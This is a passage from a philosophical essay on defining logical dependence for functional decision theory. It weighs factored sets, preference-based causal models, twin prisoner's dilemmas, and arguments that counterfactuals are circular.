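Suppose instead that the predictor goes by nationality, like MacAskill's. He expects the 300 Scots among the 1,000 agents to defect, and 10% of each nation do the opposite of what he expects. The prediction is then independent of whether it is mistaken, but the choice isn't, so the prediction comes earlier. In both cases, we get the order a functional decision theorist would want, without using a logical intervention or testing whether two systems run the same computation.

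The method gives no direction in the cases that matter most to functional decision theory. If the predictor never makes a mistake, D is always "no", its history is empty, and the argument stops at the second step. X and Y then sort the possible worlds in the same way, so they are the same variable. The same is true of the moves of exact twins, and of 7 × 13 and 7 × 14 for someone who knows that they differ by 7.

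The probabilities for the predictors came from counting agents, but with a single procedure on a single input, there is nothing to count. The output is the same every time, so it has an empty history, which makes it earlier than every uncertain fact, including tomorrow's weather. To get a more sensible result, we have to go back to the probabilities of someone who doesn't know the output.

Those probabilities may differ from person to person. One reasoner thinks the procedure returns "defect" with probability 0.3, and that the prediction has an independent 0.1 chance of being wrong. Another thinks the prediction is "defect" with probability 0.3, and that the procedure has an independent 0.1 chance of departing from it. The first concludes that the output comes earlier, and the second that the prediction does. They disagree by only four percentage points about how likely the procedure is to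 return "defect", and running it once will not show whose probabilities were better. Garrabrant's slides list deriving logical causality from logical induction as future work, and this might provide a standard for such probabilities.

Factored sets pass the reduction test and the same-relation test. Anyone with a set of worlds and a probability for each can start using them. They do better on uniqueness than a method that needs a list of variables, but the result still depends on whose worlds and probabilities we use.

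### Preferences and actions

A reasoner's choices are another possible source. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont 2024) shows how to derive a causal model from an agent's preferences between interventions. Suppose a central banker can set the interest rate, and we want to know whether she thinks a rate of 5% would lead to unemployment of 4%. We ask her to compare two interventions, one that sets only the rate to 5% and one that also sets unemployment to 4%. If she is indifferent, that suggests she expects the 5% rate to lead to 4% unemployment anyway.

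Halpern and Piermont prove that if an agent's preferences among interventions satisfy five axioms, there is a causal model, with probabilities and values for outcomes, under which the agent always prefers the intervention with the higher expected value. One axiom is that setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing. Another rules out loops, in which a variable affects itself through other variables.

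The model may not be unique. If the banker doesn't care whether unemployment is 4% or 5%, we can't tell from her preferences which she expects. Halpern and Piermont show that the model is unique exactly when her preferences always single out one value, which rules out this kind of indifference.

We could try the same thing with arithmetic. Few people care what 13 × 7 is, so we might offer an agent $100 if it is 93. We then ask whether she would pay anything to have both 7 × 13 and 13 × 7 set to 93, instead of just 7 × 13. If not, she presumably thinks that if 7 × 13 were set to 93, 13 × 7 would be 93 too.

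To answer, though, she has to consult her own opinion about what follows from what, so the method only reveals an opinion she already has. It also takes the variables and the interventions as given, and one of the axioms requires her to be certain of the equations. That excludes anyone who is unsure whether 13 × 7 depends on 7 × 13, and those are the people who need a definition. None of this is a defect for Halpern and Piermont's purpose, which is to identify an agent's causal judgements. As a definition of logical dependence, the method passes the uniqueness test for one suitable agent at a time but fails the starting-point test.

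Perhaps an agent can begin by acting, as Gijsbers and de Bruin think people do with physical causes. She could cooperate or defect on a whim and see what her twin does. If her whims come from a procedure she shares with her twin, and both have the same inputs, their moves will match every time. She might conclude that she controls her twin, but her twin would have the same reason to conclude that the control runs the other way. If she chooses by flipping a coin that only she has, their moves won't match reliably, and she will conclude that she has no control. So she can start without knowledge of dependence, but what she learns depends on what produces her choices.

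Papineau also objects more generally to starting from action, because most actions are not interventions. For example, wealthy parents are more likely to choose expensive schools, and their children may do well in exams because of the wealth. The correlation between the parents' choice and the results therefore overstates the school's effect. He concludes that we need to understand causation before we can say which actions are rational. Similarly, if a choice comes from a procedure shared with the twin, the two choices have something in common from the beginning.

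### Taking the graph as given

Functional decision theorists could leave logical dependence undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares take a graph of dependences as given, much as Pearl does with causal mechanisms. This avoids a circular definition, and every theory has to leave some terms undefined.

The drawback is that the theory can't be used to choose an action until someone supplies the graph. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* says that functional decision theory "doesn't really specify what depends on what when a change is made". Its example is an impossible world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. If we keep the usual rules of arithmetic, absurdities soon follow, as they did when we supposed that 7 × 13 was 93. If addition works differently for some numbers, the effects may be more limited. Functional decision theory doesn't specify which interpretation to use.

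On the four tests, an undefined relation fails reduction and gives a beginner nothing to start from. The same-relation test doesn't apply, because there is no definition to check. Pearl's undefined arrows and the functional decision theorist's differ most on uniqueness. An experiment can show that one of Pearl's graphs is wrong, but we have found no experiment that could show that a graph of products is wrong.

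We might instead judge a graph by how well agents do when they use it. In the prisoner's dilemma, twins who both draw an arrow from their shared procedure to each of their moves get $1,000,000 each, and twins who leave out these arrows get $1,000 each. This difference seems to support including the arrows, but to treat it as a reason for adopting a graph, an agent has to consider how she would do if she adopted a different one, which is another question about dependence.

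### Counterfactuals from the inside

Chris Leong, who writes about decision theory online, thinks that this happens with all counterfactuals, claims about what would happen if something were different. In *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals*, Leong (2022) restates his view that they make sense only from within a perspective that already uses them. He asks why nobody assumes that the world would explode if they published a blog post. The obvious answer is that people who reasoned like that would make worse decisions, but that answer is itself a counterfactual. Leong accepts the circle because he thinks that otherwise we would reach a point where we have no justification at all.

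Leong gives an example of how circular reasoning can make progress, based on an argument by Stephen Casper. In the example, an agent outside the universe uses causal decision theory to choose the source code for an agent inside it. Casper argues that the outside agent should choose code that follows functional decision theory. This seems self-undermining, since we would be using causal decision theory to justify abandoning it. Leong replies that we have to start reasoning from somewhere, and that we can revise our starting point based on the conclusions we reach from it.

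That seems reasonable, but Casper's argument doesn't fully justify functional decision theory. If a predictor will read an agent's code, changing the code physically causes a different prediction in the ordinary way, and a causal decision theorist can take that into account. If a stranger has independently built a twin with the same code, changing one agent's code has no effect on the twin. If the outside agent is choosing the code for only one of them, she has no causal reason to make it cooperate.

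*Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, by tailcalled (2022), won the $1,000 prize Leong offered for the best discussion of whether counterfactuals are circular. On this view, causation is a real feature of the universe, while people make up counterfactuals by altering a causal model. Evolution explains why people reason about causes. It produced many organisms that differed slightly in their DNA, and those that reasoned causally left more descendants. We can say this without counterfactuals because it only describes what happened. However, tailcalled concedes that the circularity may return if we add that these organisms multiplied because of the way they reasoned.

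The same essay sketches a proof that, under certain conditions, the best program to deploy is one that acts like a causal decision theorist. One condition is that the program affects the world only through its outputs. If its code is on a public website, somebody might use it to predict the program's choices, and the proof fails. So the argument supports ordinary causal reasoning in exactly the cases where functional decision theory adds nothing. A commenter objects more broadly that we already need a decision theory to decide whether one decision theory does better than another.

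An evolutionary argument could again avoid counterfactuals, but it wouldn't favor any one account of logical dependence, because selection acts only on what programs do. Suppose programs play the prisoner's dilemma against exact copies of themselves, and those that win more money leave more descendants. Programs that cooperate will take over. One might cooperate because its graph has an arrow from a shared procedure to both moves, another because its graph has an arrow from its own move to its copy's, and a third might have no graph and follow evidential decision theory. All three win $1,000,000 a game, so they leave equally many descendants.
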